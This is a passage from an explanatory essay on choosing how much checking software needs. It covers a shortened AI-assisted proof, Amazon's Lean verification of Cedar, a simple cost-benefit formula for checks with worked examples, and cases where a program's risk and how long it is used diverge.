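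A 76,000-line version, less than a two-hundredth the length of the original, followed on 25 November. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports independent checks of the proof. Both versions are correct, so a correct proof can still be far longer than it needs to be. The extra length does no harm to a theorem nobody will need to change, but it would matter a great deal in a program somebody has to maintain.

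### Matching the checks to the software

Proof is easiest to justify for a small piece of code that much other code depends on. Amazon Web Services uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who can access what, according to the Lean project's website. Its engineers prove the properties for a model of Cedar, then test whether the production code behaves the same way. They do not have to verify every program that uses Cedar.

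For other code, a rough calculation can show which checks are worth their cost. Suppose a check takes *c* hours, lowers the chance of a serious failure by *d*, and saves *s* hours on each of *n* later changes. If a failure would cost *H* hours, the check pays for itself when

*c* < *d* × *H* + *n* × *s*.

In the imaginary five-year system from the previous section, generated code added a 10% chance of a 500-hour incident. Attack tests that halved this risk would be worth spending up to 25 hours on. A clean-up that saved 15 minutes on each of 240 changes would be worth up to 60 hours. For the script that somebody runs once, halving a 1% chance of losing 10 hours is worth three minutes, which is about enough time to try the script on a copy of the data.

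How long a program will be used does not always indicate how much harm it could do. A program that moves a hospital's patient records to a new database may run only once, so it hardly matters whether its code is tidy, but it needs a backup, a trial run and a careful comparison of the records before and after. A chart of office electricity use may last ten years without being able to hurt anyone, so money is better spent on removing its duplicate code than on testing it against attacks. A payment service needs both maintainable code and checks against harm, along with a human reviewer who understands the code.

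Both estimates can go out of date. A prototype that needed only three minutes of checking may have paying customers a few months later, still with the same code and tests. A team can decide in advance what will trigger a fuller check, such as the first real customer record or the first change by someone who did not build the prototype.
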